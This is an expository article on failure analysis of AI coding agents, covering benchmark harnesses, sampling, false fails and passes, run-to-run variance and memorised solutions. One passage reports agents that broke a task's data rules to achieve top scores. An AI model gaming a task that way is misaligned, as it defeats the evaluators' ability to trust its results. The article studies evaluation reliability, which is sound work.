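# Failure Analysis and Case Studies in Evaluating AI Agents on Software Engineering Tasks

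## What a failure analysis adds to a pass rate

Coding agents are language models with tools for reading files, running commands and editing code. Researchers usually measure them on a benchmark, a fixed set of programming tasks with automatic checks, and report the share of tasks that each agent completes. In a failure analysis, researchers read the step-by-step records of individual attempts and work out how they went wrong.

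A small bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites, shows what such a record can contain. Django's `floatformat` filter rounds numbers for display on web pages. Zíma reported in *Filter floatformat drops precision in decimal numbers* that the filter lost digits. Given 42.12345678901234567890 and a request for 20 decimal places, it printed 42.12345678901234400000. A one-line change fixes the bug, which occurred because the code converted exact decimal numbers to floating-point numbers before formatting them. Floating-point numbers keep only 16 or 17 significant digits.

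The bug later became a benchmark task, django-15863. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) compared two attempts at it. Both agents used the same surrounding software, SWE-agent, but one ran on Claude 4 Sonnet and the other on GPT-4. The attempts took 37 and 36 actions. The Claude agent browsed the code, reproduced the bug, made a single clean edit, ran several checks before submitting, and passed. The GPT-4 agent also found the right file, but it edited the file repeatedly, produced 28 syntax errors, never ran the project's own tests, and failed.

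A leaderboard shows this as one pass and one fail. An agent that misread the bug report, or one that fixed the bug but broke something else, would have received the same fail as GPT-4.

### How a coding benchmark reaches a verdict

In this field, an *agent* is a model together with its *scaffold*, which consists of the prompts, the tools, and the loop that passes each tool's output back to the model and asks for the next action. SWE-agent is a scaffold. Some authors, including Mehtiyev and Assunção, also call a scaffold a "framework". A *run* is one attempt by one agent at one task. A *trajectory* is the step-by-step record of a run, containing the agent's actions, the environment's responses (test results, error messages, file contents), and usually the reasoning that the model wrote down.

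Most of the tasks discussed here are *issue resolution*. An issue is a report, like Zíma's, that a user or developer files about a bug or a missing feature. The agent has to change the code repository to fix the bug or add the feature, and it outputs a patch, a list of lines to remove and add. Benchmark builders pick issues that the project has already closed, so every task comes with a *reference patch*, the fix that the human developers made. Some papers call it the gold patch.

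The best-known benchmark of this kind is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented as a cleaned-up subset of an older benchmark, SWE-bench. It has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python repositories. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It does not get the tests. When the run is over, a *test harness* applies the agent's patch and runs two groups of tests:

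- FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the original code and pass once the developers' fix is in. They check that the patch solves the reported problem.
- PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the developers' fix. They check that the patch has not broken anything unrelated.

The harness records the task as resolved only if both groups pass. An agent's *resolve rate* is the share of tasks it resolves.

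The harness never compares the agent's patch with the reference patch, so an agent can fix the bug in any way that passes the tests. The accuracy of the verdict therefore depends on the tests. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark, with three people reviewing each task, and removed 68.3% of them for vague issue descriptions, unfair tests or other defects. Even after screening, tests can pass a faulty patch or fail a correct one. The reference patch for django-15863 passes its tests even though it introduced a new bug. Issaris (2023), in *floatformat() crashes on "0.0000"*, found that Django's filter crashed on certain zeros and traced the crash to the commit that had fixed Zíma's bug.

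Three other benchmarks come up often. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) is a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified, with 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories and reference patches that average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. Terminal-Bench consists of tasks that an agent carries out through a command-line terminal, many of them unrelated to program repair. In SWT-Bench, the agent writes a test for the reported bug instead of fixing it. The test must fail on the faulty code and pass once the reference patch is applied.

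### Failure analysis, failure taxonomies and case studies

*Failure analysis* is the systematic study of *failures*, which are runs that end unresolved. An *error* is a wrong step within a run, which the agent may still correct. GPT-4's run contained 28 syntax errors, but it counts as a failure only because it ended without a working patch.

Analysts who read enough failed runs notice recurring problems, which they record as failure modes. A *failure taxonomy* is an organised set of these modes, with definitions and rules for deciding which one a run belongs to. In a *case study*, the researcher examines one or a few runs or deployments in detail, in context and with several kinds of evidence. For django-15863, that evidence could be the two trajectories, the original bug report, the developers' fix and the later crash report.

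Benchmark scoring applies one rule to every run, takes little effort, and uses only the final state of the code. Debugging one's own agent is closer to failure analysis, since the developer reads the same trajectories in much the same way. But the developer wants a working agent soon, so they can look at whichever runs annoyed them most, change a prompt, and stop when the problem goes away, without ever defining the problem or counting how often it occurred. Someone who publishes a failure analysis has to state which runs it covers and define the categories well enough that another reader would sort the same runs the same way.

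Deng and colleagues' own analysis of SWE-bench Pro gives an idea of the return on that effort. They drew up a list of failure modes by hand from a sample of trajectories, then had GPT-5 read the last 20 turns of each unresolved run and choose one mode for it. In the runs they analysed, agents with GPT-5 and with Claude Opus 4.1 had similar resolve rates, 25.9% and 22.7%. Their failures looked quite different. Of GPT-5's failed runs, 72.8% ended without a submitted patch, and the judge put nearly all of those down to misuse of tools. Of Opus 4.1's failed runs, 74.2% did end with a submitted patch, and the most common verdict on those was that the patch was valid code but a wrong solution. Anyone trying to improve the two agents would start in different places. (A budget cap of 50 turns and two dollars per run probably matters here as well. GPT-5 resolved 41.8% of the tasks in the paper's headline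 results, so some of the missing patches may be runs that simply ran out of money.)

*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) makes the same kind of comparison for 60 pairs of agents instead of one pair of models, using a corpus of 143,209 trajectories. The agents in each pair shared a scaffold, and their resolve rates were within one percentage point of each other on at least 50 tasks that both attempted. The paper compares each pair on six measures of workflow, including the number of actions, the share of actions spent exploring the code, and how often the agent ran tests. All 60 pairs differed on at least two measures, and 58 differed on at least three.

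Some of the differences between agents could be luck, since the same agent rarely does the same thing twice. To check this, the repeated runs of single agents were also split into halves, and each agent was compared with itself. The halves differed on three or more measures in only 0.78% of the splits, so the differences between agents are real. But they are differences in workflow, and they cover successful runs as well as failed ones. Two agents with equal pass rates may also have solved different tasks. The result makes it very hard to argue that two agents with the same score work in the same way, but it doesn't explain why any particular run failed.

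Failure analysis is older than language models. In 1992 Ram Chillarege and colleagues at IBM published Orthogonal Defect Classification, a scheme for sorting a software project's defects by type and by the activity that exposed them, so that managers could judge the development process from the mix of defects. In 2015 Zichao Qi and colleagues examined patches from earlier automated program repair systems and found that most of those that passed the tests were wrong, many because they just deleted functionality. Case study research came into software engineering from the social sciences, and Per Runeson and Martin Höst published widely used guidelines for it in 2009. For agents, the SWE-agent team defined failure categories by hand and used a language model to assign them, an approach that Deng and colleagues followed.

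### What happened, how often, why, and where else

Studies of failed runs can try to answer four different questions, and evidence that answers one often helps little in answering the others.

What happened in a run is easiest to establish because the trajectory records it. Counting 28 syntax errors, for example, requires no theory. The reasoning a model writes down is less reliable evidence, since it may not match whatever produced the action. Badertdinov and Golubev exclude it and limit their claims to agents' observable actions.

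Measuring how often something happens requires a sample, a definition and a denominator, and it is easy to lose track of the denominator. Deng and colleagues' table assigns 257 of Opus 4.1's failed runs to "wrong solution". That is 50.3% of the failed runs with a submitted patch, or 37% of all the failed runs in the table, but the paper's text puts the share at 35.9%. The table also lists 789 failed runs for GPT-4o on a set of 731 tasks, which cannot be right if each task got one attempt. The contrast between GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 is large enough to hold despite these discrepancies, but a difference of a few percentage points between two failure modes would not be.

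The django-15863 example can mislead readers about why the two agents performed differently. They had the same task and scaffold, and the model probably made most of the difference, since across all of SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent resolved 66.6% of tasks with Claude 4 Sonnet and 22.6% with GPT-4. But Mehtiyev and Assunção used leaderboard submissions that different teams had collected at different times, with a single run per agent and task, and they say they could not fully rule out the effect of differences between editing tools. Perhaps GPT-4 was bad at writing code, or perhaps it had trouble with the particular editing command in its version of the scaffold. Either problem would produce syntax errors. To tell them apart, someone would have to give GPT-4 a different editing tool, keep everything else the same, and run it several times.

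A failure found in one study may not turn up elsewhere. Mehtiyev and Assunção studied 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents, a large collection for the field, but it covers only Python code from 12 open-source projects. They warn that their results may not carry over to other languages or to companies' private code. Findings from coding benchmarks can also become outdated within a few months.

### Where coding agents stand in late 2026

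Mehtiyev and Assunção found that, as of February 2026, the best agent on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard failed on more than 20% of the tasks. By June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 95.0%, according to a table in R&D World (2026) compiled from the developers' own launch documents. That score leaves about 25 of the 500 tasks unresolved.

Benchmark builders have responded with harder sets. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports the top score on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a version that tests agents on completing business workflows. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, introduced a benchmark that scores patches on whether a maintainer could merge them. It uses a weighted list of criteria and gives a zero to any patch that misses an essential one, so its scores are not resolve rates.

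| Benchmark | Model | Date | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-4o | August 2024 | 33.2% | OpenAI |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 95.0% | R&D World |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 43.6% | Deng and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 80.0% | R&D World |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 84.3% | R&D World |
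| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Claude Opus 5 | 2026 | 43.5% | *Claude Debuts Another Opus* |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | 45.5% | Cognition |

Newer models have come out since June. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put Claude Fable 5.1 slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 167 to 164, on the software engineering index from the research group Epoch AI. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second in general ability, but found GPT-6.2 Astra no better than GPT-6 Astra at coding. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol lost three points on the coding index. The testers traced the loss mainly to one component of the index, where the model omitted key facts more often than its predecessor had.

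Most published failure analyses describe agents much weaker than these. The GPT-4 agent in the Django example failed on more than three quarters of SWE-bench Verified, and every model in Deng and colleagues' failure table left roughly three quarters or more of its tasks unresolved. Even if syntax errors account for a third of a weak agent's failures, we can't infer their share of the failures of a strong agent that fails only 5% of tasks. Some complaints about current agents also concern problems that hidden tests are unlikely to catch. Cognition reports from its work with Devin that models still struggle to infer what a user wants, respect unwritten constraints, and foresee the long-term consequences of a change.

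## Choosing which runs to study

Reading trajectories is slow. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*, spent about 620 person-hours labelling the failures on 150 issues, or roughly four hours per issue. Reading all 9,374 trajectories in Mehtiyev and Assunção's collection that way would be impractical, so researchers select some runs to study, and how they select them limits what they can claim.

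### Population and unit

The *population* is whatever the claim is about, such as every task in a benchmark or every bug that developers hand to a coding agent. The *sampling frame* is the list researchers draw from, which usually covers only part of the population. Baltes and Ralph (2020) point out in *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* that there is no complete list of the world's software projects or bugs. They reviewed 120 papers from four leading venues and found random selection in only 17 of 204 sampling stages. In 11 of those 17, the researchers drew at random from a set that was not itself a random sample.

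Failure analyses of agents tend to do the same. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, shuffled the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and took the first 100. This sample supports estimates for SWE-bench Verified, but not for Java projects or company code. A random sample can also be unbalanced. SymPy, a mathematics library, supplies 15% of the benchmark's tasks but only 8% of this sample, and tasks that a human could fix within 15 minutes make up 38.8% of the benchmark but only 30% of the sample. Drawing the same share of tasks from each project and difficulty level (*stratified* sampling) would have prevented this.

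It also matters whether failures are counted by run or by task. Jiang and colleagues ran three models three times on each task, which gave 900 runs and 243 failures, but many of those are repeated failures on the same task. Gemini 3 Pro's 82 failed runs, for example, came from just 31 tasks. It failed every attempt at 24 of them and some attempts at the other 7.

This could explain why each of the three models failed exactly nine times by following a misleading hint. If three tasks had bad hints and every model failed them on all three attempts, each model would have exactly nine such failures. Jiang and colleagues interpret the match as a limitation that frontier models share, but the finding may rest on only three tasks.

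Badertdinov and Golubev avoid this problem by averaging an agent's five runs on a task before comparing agents, so each task counts once. Counting errors instead of runs also changes the denominator, so 30% of errors is not the same as 30% of failed runs. Liu and colleagues report 342 "failure instances" on their 150 issues because several tools can fail on one issue and annotators could give a run more than one failure mode.

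### Random samples and their margins

Liu and colleagues took public logs from three tools that all used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two were agents, OpenHands and Tools + Claude, and the third, Agentless, follows a fixed sequence of steps. At least one tool failed on 329 of the 500 tasks. The researchers drew 150 of these tasks at random, reporting "a 95% confidence level and a margin of error of 5%".

The margin is how far a percentage in the sample is likely to sit from the percentage in the whole pool. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* from a pool of *N*, it is approximately

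margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √((N − n)/(N − 1))

The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, and researchers usually set *p* to 0.5, which gives the widest margin. The last factor, the finite-population correction, shrinks the margin when the sample is a large share of the pool. With *n* = 150 and *N* = 329, the margin is 8.0 points before the correction and 5.9 points after it. A margin of 5 points would have required 178 issues.

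The 5.9-point margin of error applies only to statements about all 329 issues together, while the paper's most interesting findings are about individual tools. This matters more than the missing 0.9 points, which make little difference. OpenHands failed on 235 of the 500 tasks, and 108 of those failures are in the sample, so its margin is about 6.9 points. Another passage in the paper describes 150 failed cases "drawn evenly" across the three tools, which would mean 50 cases each and a margin of about 12 points for OpenHands. The published percentages fit 108 better. Verification-stage errors are reported in 49.1% of OpenHands' failures, which is 53 out of 108. With 50 cases, every percentage would be an even whole number.

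The uncertainty is greater still for smaller groups. Among OpenHands' failures on hard tasks, 64% have verification-stage errors, but the sample contains only 20 hard issues, so a single run changes that figure by at least five percentage points. The formula also accounts only for random sampling error. It leaves out labelling mistakes and the chance that the same tool would fail on different tasks if it were run again.

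Researchers can also choose cases for a specific reason, which is called *purposive* sampling. Baltes and Ralph defend it, particularly for qualitative work, as long as researchers don't present the sample as representative. Mehtiyev and Assunção selected 12 tasks that none of their 19 agents solved, even though the human fix changed at most ten lines in one file. Even one such task is enough to show that a small fix isn't always easy, but the 12 together can't show how often the same difficulty causes ordinary failures. The same limit applies to a single run chosen for a case study.

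### Reading only the failures

Liu and colleagues' pool leaves out the 171 tasks that all three tools solved, and their failure taxonomy covers only failed runs. This selection is enough to describe what failures look like, but it can't establish that a behaviour makes failure more likely, because the behaviour may be just as common in successful runs.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs on Terminal-Bench in *Failure as a Process*. Visible signs of an error appeared in 72% of the failed runs and 74% of the successful ones. About 65% of the runs with a visible error sign failed, compared with 66% of all runs, so the sign is useless for predicting failure. Someone who read only the failed runs might have taken it for a warning. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error.

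Choosing tasks by outcome has a similar effect. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, all 19 agents failed 55 tasks, all solved 29, and some but not all solved the remaining 416, which are called *contested*. Only contested tasks let researchers compare a success and a failure on the same problem, which is one way to control for difficulty. But whether a task is contested depends on which agents attempt it. Claude Fable 5 left only about 25 tasks unresolved, so it solved at least about 30 of the 55 that all 19 agents failed.

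### Runs that drop out

Zhao and colleagues planned 5,040 runs but kept only 1,794, or 36%, for their final set. They planned for 21 combinations of model and scaffold to attempt 240 tasks each, but 1,197 runs ended abnormally or never finished, which left 3,843. To compare the systems on equal terms, they then kept only the 89 tasks for which they had runs from all 21 combinations. Those tasks would have given 1,869 runs, but 75 were missing because of failed executions.

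The aborted runs must have been concentrated in particular tasks, most likely long ones and ones with fragile setups. If each run had the same 24% chance of aborting, a task would keep all 21 runs about once in 300 times, so only about one of the 240 tasks would have survived, but 89 did. The 75 missing runs suggest that the rule was a little looser in practice, but not by enough to explain the difference.

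Zhao and colleagues attribute 9.4% of failures to the environment, meaning obstacles outside the agent's control. But they exclude the aborted runs as outside the scope of agent behaviour, and they write that these runs stemmed mainly from infrastructure and the test harness. The 9.4% therefore covers only runs in which the environment worked well enough for the agent to finish. If every aborted run were an environment failure, and the completed runs they set aside resembled the ones they analysed, the environment would account for about 38% of failures.

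The real figure is probably lower, because the excluded runs include timeouts. An agent stuck in a loop also runs out of time, so leaving out timeouts makes looping look rarer than it is. Excluding aborted runs is reasonable for a study of how agents reason, but someone deciding whether to deploy an agent needs them counted, preferably on a separate line.

It is better to lose fewer runs to begin with. In pilot tests, Jiang and colleagues noticed that a $3 limit per attempt sometimes stopped the agent before it submitted a patch. They raised the limit to $5, and none of their 900 runs reached it.

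### How many runs per task

Many benchmark scores rest on a single run per task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 runs in total. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each next token. Each combination's best and worst scores differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 points. Scores varied even at temperature zero, where the model should always choose the likeliest token, because rounding and the way servers batch requests still introduce small differences.

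In two of Bjarnason and colleagues' runs on the task django-9296, the model Qwen3-32B, at temperature zero, began with the same 93 tokens. One run then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The "search" run looked in a single file, inserted new code in the wrong place, broke the syntax and failed. The "check" run searched a whole directory and passed. Bjarnason and colleagues trace the outcome to that early difference in wording, which is plausible, although the runs also had many later chances to diverge. Either way, an analyst who saw only the failed run would not learn that the same agent can solve the task.

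Agents often solve a task on some attempts and fail it on others. For Devstral-2 with a minimal scaffold, Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that at least one of five attempts succeeds on 76.2% of tasks (pass@5) and that all five succeed on 49.1% (pass^5). The remaining 27.1% of tasks, the difference between the two, have mixed outcomes. Jiang and colleagues also found mixed outcomes. They ran the test harness three times on every patch and got identical results, so the variation came from the agents. *WatchPoint* (2026) compares pairs of equivalent runs of web development agents at temperature zero. In *AgentLens* (2026), a mid-range model attempted 32 test scenarios five times.

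| Source | Model | Tasks | Runs per task | Mixed outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 3 | 7% |
| Jiang and colleagues | GPT-5 | 100 | 3 | 14% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 100 | 3 | 16% |
| *WatchPoint* | M2.7 | 980 | 2 | 11.5% |
| *WatchPoint* | GLM-5 | 820 | 2 | 12.7% |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | Devstral-2 | 500 | 5 (estimated from 10) | 27.1% |
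| *AgentLens* | GLM-5.1 | 32 | 5 | 50% |

A task attempted more times is more likely to have both passes and failures, so the rows aren't directly comparable. The *AgentLens* case still shows that many tasks can switch between passing and failing while the overall score stays steady. The model's score had a standard deviation of just 0.94 between runs on a 100-point scale.

The Devstral-2 figures also give an idea of how many failures are flukes. A single run fails on 36.5% of tasks, while all five runs fail on 23.8%, so about a third of the failures in any one run are on tasks the agent would solve at least once in five attempts. A taxonomy built from one run per task mixes these failures with ones the agent repeats every time, and the two kinds probably need different remedies. Stronger agents fail less often, but their remaining failures aren't necessarily repeatable.

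The number of runs needed depends on the claim. One run can show that a failure is possible. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point difference in resolve rate between two agents takes about 9 full runs of the benchmark per agent, and a one-point difference takes 36. Claims about differences in behaviour also need repeated runs. When Badertdinov and Golubev compared agents with themselves, at least one of the six measures of behaviour differed in 30.5% of comparisons. A difference on one measure is therefore weak evidence that two agents work differently.

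Rare failure modes take the most runs to find. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on one machine-learning task. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, including the seven with the highest scores. At that rate, a researcher has about a 9% chance of seeing at least one violation in three runs and needs 92 runs for a 95% chance.

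Repeated runs are no substitute for more tasks, though, because 300 runs on 100 tasks are still evidence about only 100 tasks. When there isn't time to read every run, it makes sense to run each task several times, use the harness to sort the failures into persistent and occasional ones, and read some of each.

### Reusing public trajectories

Generating runs is expensive. Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment used 25.58 billion tokens. Leaderboard submissions are free to download, and other researchers can check an analysis against the same records. The submissions also cover far more systems than one group could afford to run. Mehtiyev and Assunção used them to compare 19 agents on the same 500 tasks. Zhao and colleagues took 71.4% of their data from an earlier public release and generated the rest under the same protocol.

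The drawback is that someone else made all the choices. Teams decide which version of their agent to submit, and presumably not the worst one. Submissions may have gaps, too: three of Mehtiyev and Assunção's agents have only 443 to 499 runs because of timeouts or infrastructure failures. Public collections often have one run per task, though they don't have to. Badertdinov and Golubev used trajectories from SWE-rebench, a leaderboard with newer tasks and models, and had five runs per task for their main comparisons. (Badertdinov also helped build that benchmark, so this is less a case of finding good public data than of producing it.)

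Researchers who study a public trajectory also can't rerun the agent with a different editing tool, or nine more times with the same settings, unless the team released its scaffold and the model is still available.

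## Checking that the benchmark's verdict is right

Before asking why a run failed, an analyst has to check that it did fail. A test harness can reject a correct patch (a *false fail*) or accept a defective one (a *false pass*).

A false fail puts a successful run among the failures. The analyst then looks for a mistake and will probably find one, because most trajectories contain a few missteps. A false pass is harder to notice because the run never reaches the analyst. The taxonomy therefore lacks whatever went wrong in that run, and any comparison of failed and successful runs puts it in the wrong group.

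### Tracing a rejection to the tests

Jiang and colleagues built a check for false fails into their reading of 243 failed runs. They worked through one repository at a time and began with the tasks that had the fewest failures, so they knew the code by the time they reached the hard cases. For each run they followed the same steps:

1. Compare the agent's patch with the reference patch. Which files does each one change, and do the two behave the same way?
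2. If the patches alone don't explain the failure, rebuild the repository as it stood before the fix and read the surrounding code.
3. Follow the trajectory to the earliest point where the agent left a path that could have led to a correct fix.
4. If the agent's work passed its own reproduction script but failed the harness, read the hidden tests and see exactly what they check.

A rejected patch counted as correct only if several reviewers agreed that it met the issue's requirements and matched the intent of the reference patch.

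The task django-14771 illustrates the procedure. Django's development server restarts itself when the code changes, and the issue asked it to pass Python's `-X` options to the new process. Gemini 3 Pro's patch put the flag and its value in the argument list as two items, `-X` and `utf8`, while the developers' patch joins them into one, `-Xutf8`. Python accepts both forms, and the patch passed Gemini's own test script. But the hidden test accepts only one exact argument list, so the harness recorded a failure.

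Jiang and colleagues also blame the tests for django-13023, where I think the case is weaker.

The issue describes a decimal field that crashes with a `TypeError`, and the agents' patch catches that exception. The tests also require the code to handle `ValueError`, which the issue doesn't mention. But Python raises a `ValueError` when code converts an empty list to a decimal, so with the agents' patch the field still crashes on a slightly different bad input. A strict reviewer could fairly call the patch incomplete.

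In total, Jiang and colleagues put 40 of the 243 failures (16.5%) down to the evaluation. Counting those 40 runs as correct moves the pass rate from 73.0% to 77.4%, if no accepted patch was wrong. Each task had nine runs, so the 40 could come from as few as five tasks. (The 40 belong to a larger category, "Validation & Harness Constraints", with 61 failures. The other 21 are real faults, such as a fix that breaks unrelated code, so it would be a mistake to blame the harness for all 61.)

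Their procedure can also miss a false fail. In pylint-4661, the issue was a request for the code checker pylint to stop storing data in `~/.pylint.d` and to follow a standard that puts it under `~/.local/share/`. GPT-5's patch did so. Jiang and colleagues classified the failure as "hardcoding / bad practices" because the reference patch uses a library that picks a suitable folder on each operating system. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, blame the test, which accepts only the library's *cache* folder, not the location given in the issue. None of the 30 leading leaderboard submissions passed the test.

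Jiang and colleagues report three hardcoding failures for each of their three models. Like the matching counts for misleading hints, these could be repeated failures, here on a single task. If that task is pylint-4661, the whole hardcoding category comes from one faulty test.

### How common false fails are

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team re-checked any problem they flagged. They found material flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82 of them:

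- In 35.5%, the tests enforce implementation details that a correct fix doesn't need. The tests for pylint-4551 import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a patch without a function of that name fails on import.
- In 18.8%, the tests check functionality that the description leaves out. The developers' change behind sympy-18199 fixed three issues. The task describes one of them, and the tests cover all three.
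- The remaining 5.1% have assorted other flaws.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that a model struggled with. But failure analysts study similar tasks, so this sample is arguably more useful to them than a representative one.

Aggarwal and Hu gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the issue and the tests for each of the 500 tasks, but not the reference patch. They flagged a task if both models predicted that some reasonable correct fix would fail the tests, which was the case for 117 tasks (23%). Among tasks that earlier human audits had classified, this method flagged 89% of the overly strict ones and 4% of the sound ones.

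They then had Claude loosen the flagged tests and reran 2,186 rejected patches from the top 30 submissions. The loosened tests still had to fail on the unfixed code and pass with the reference patch. Of the 2,186 patches, 1,331 (61%) now passed. The 30 submissions have about 3,840 unresolved results in total, so if all 1,331 patches were correct, roughly 35% of the recorded failures would be false.

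That figure is probably too high, since a looser test also accepts some bad patches. The loosened test for pylint-4661 would accept `/tmp/pylint`, a path nobody requested. When Aggarwal and Hu forced Claude to loosen tests that neither model had flagged, 29% of the previously rejected patches on those tasks passed.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) gives a much lower estimate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had project maintainers review 31 rejected patches covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue. Because the sample is so small, the true rate could be as high as about 19%. METR also asked whether a maintainer would merge the patch, and a patch can fix the bug but still be too untidy to merge.

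Switching benchmarks doesn't avoid the problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. Its report, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

### Defective patches that pass

The task in django-10973 is to make Django pass the PostgreSQL password to another program through an environment variable. Environment variables must be strings, so the reference patch converts the password to one. Twenty-five agent patches skip the conversion and crash if the password is configured as a number. They all passed because the original tests use only string passwords.

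*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found this case by strengthening the benchmark's tests. A language model wrote tests for code around the fix that the original tests never ran. A model also wrote plausible but wrong patches, and the researchers added tests to catch those that passed. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously accepted patches (19.8%) and cut the leading agent's score from 78.8% to 62.2%.

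Strengthened tests can also be unfair. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, point out that Yu and colleagues had to revise or remove new tests on 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests were tied to details of the reference patch. The django-10973 example is debatable too. As in django-13023, the agents' patch handles the case in the issue but crashes on a related input that the issue doesn't mention. Yu and colleagues call such a patch defective, while Jiang and colleagues call it correct. (Guancheng Wang and Lionel Briand are authors on both papers.) Either position is defensible, but an analyst has to apply the same one to passes and failures.

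Other checks give lower rates. Wu and colleagues describe an audit called PatchDiff, which ran each project's full test suite, instead of the benchmark's selection, on 877 accepted patches from three systems. This exposed 68 faulty patches, or 7.8%. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier manual analysis of 251 patches from SWE-agent with GPT-4, which found that 12.75% were wrong but had passed.

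PatchDiff also generated new tests to compare the behaviour of the agent's patch with that of the reference patch, and found differences in 260 patches. Reviewers examined 77 of these and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide on the other 51. A difference from the reference patch is a reason to look closer, but it often isn't enough to determine whether the agent's patch is correct. Some wrong verdicts come from the software that reads the test logs rather than the tests themselves. In UTBoost, another audit that Wu and colleagues cover, repairing this software changed the outcome for 79 patches on SWE-bench Verified.

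METR used a stricter standard: whether maintainers would merge the patch. Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 265 AI patches that had passed the tests and 47 human patches that the projects had merged, without knowing whether a human or an AI had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human patches. After adjusting for that, METR concludes that maintainers would refuse to merge roughly half of the passing AI patches.

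This is not a false-pass rate of 50%, because the maintainers rejected patches for poor code quality as well as for failing to fix the issue or breaking other code, and a poorly written patch can still be correct. The agents also had no chance to respond to feedback, as human contributors normally do. METR had tried a similar comparison in 2025 with 18 tasks, one model and its own staff as reviewers, but those tasks were far larger, and METR cautions against comparing the results directly.

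In the *AgentLens* paper on "lucky passes", Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues examine how an agent worked instead of the patch it produced. They merge several passing runs on a task into a map of known routes to a solution, then score other runs on how well their steps match the map and how orderly their work is. Of 1,136 passing runs by eight models, 122 (10.7%) scored low enough to count as lucky. The share ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

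A lucky pass may still be correct. In 42 of the 122 runs, the agent reached its patch by trial and error, and the patch may be good. Another 15 took an unusual but valid approach. The 41 runs that *AgentLens* labels "incomplete implementation" are the most suspect, because a partial fix apparently passed tests that had gaps. But *AgentLens* assigns even this label from automatic measurements of the trajectory, not from a review of the code. The score is therefore more useful for choosing which passing runs to read than for deciding which verdicts to overturn.

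### Solutions the model remembers

SWE-bench tasks come from public repositories, so a model may have seen the fix during training. If it reproduces that fix, the patch works and the verdict is correct, but the trajectory is poor evidence of how the agent handles an unfamiliar bug. An analyst who compares it with a failed run might credit the success to efficient searching when the model already knew where to look. Wu and colleagues recommend checking for memorisation separately from weak tests, since a task's age doesn't determine how good its tests are.

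In OpenAI's example, django-14725, the tests require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. The task was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI had considered them almost impossible.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the fix or exact wording for some tasks. GPT-5 could see the reference patch and might have revealed the answer, so another model checked the strongest cases for this. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) reports a similar test that began with only the task's ID and fragments of the issue. Every model tested showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of tasks and recalled patch or test content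 on more than 18%.

Some apparent memorisation is good guessing. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites earlier work in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, but also up to 53% of the time on files from outside the benchmark. The gap between the two figures is better evidence of memorisation than the 76% alone.

Memorisation probably matters more for today's strongest agents than it did for older ones. Claude Fable 5 left only about 25 tasks unresolved, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers found flawed. It may have remembered the answers, but it may also have worked out the unstated details from conventions in the code, or some of the tests may be fairer than the reviewers thought.

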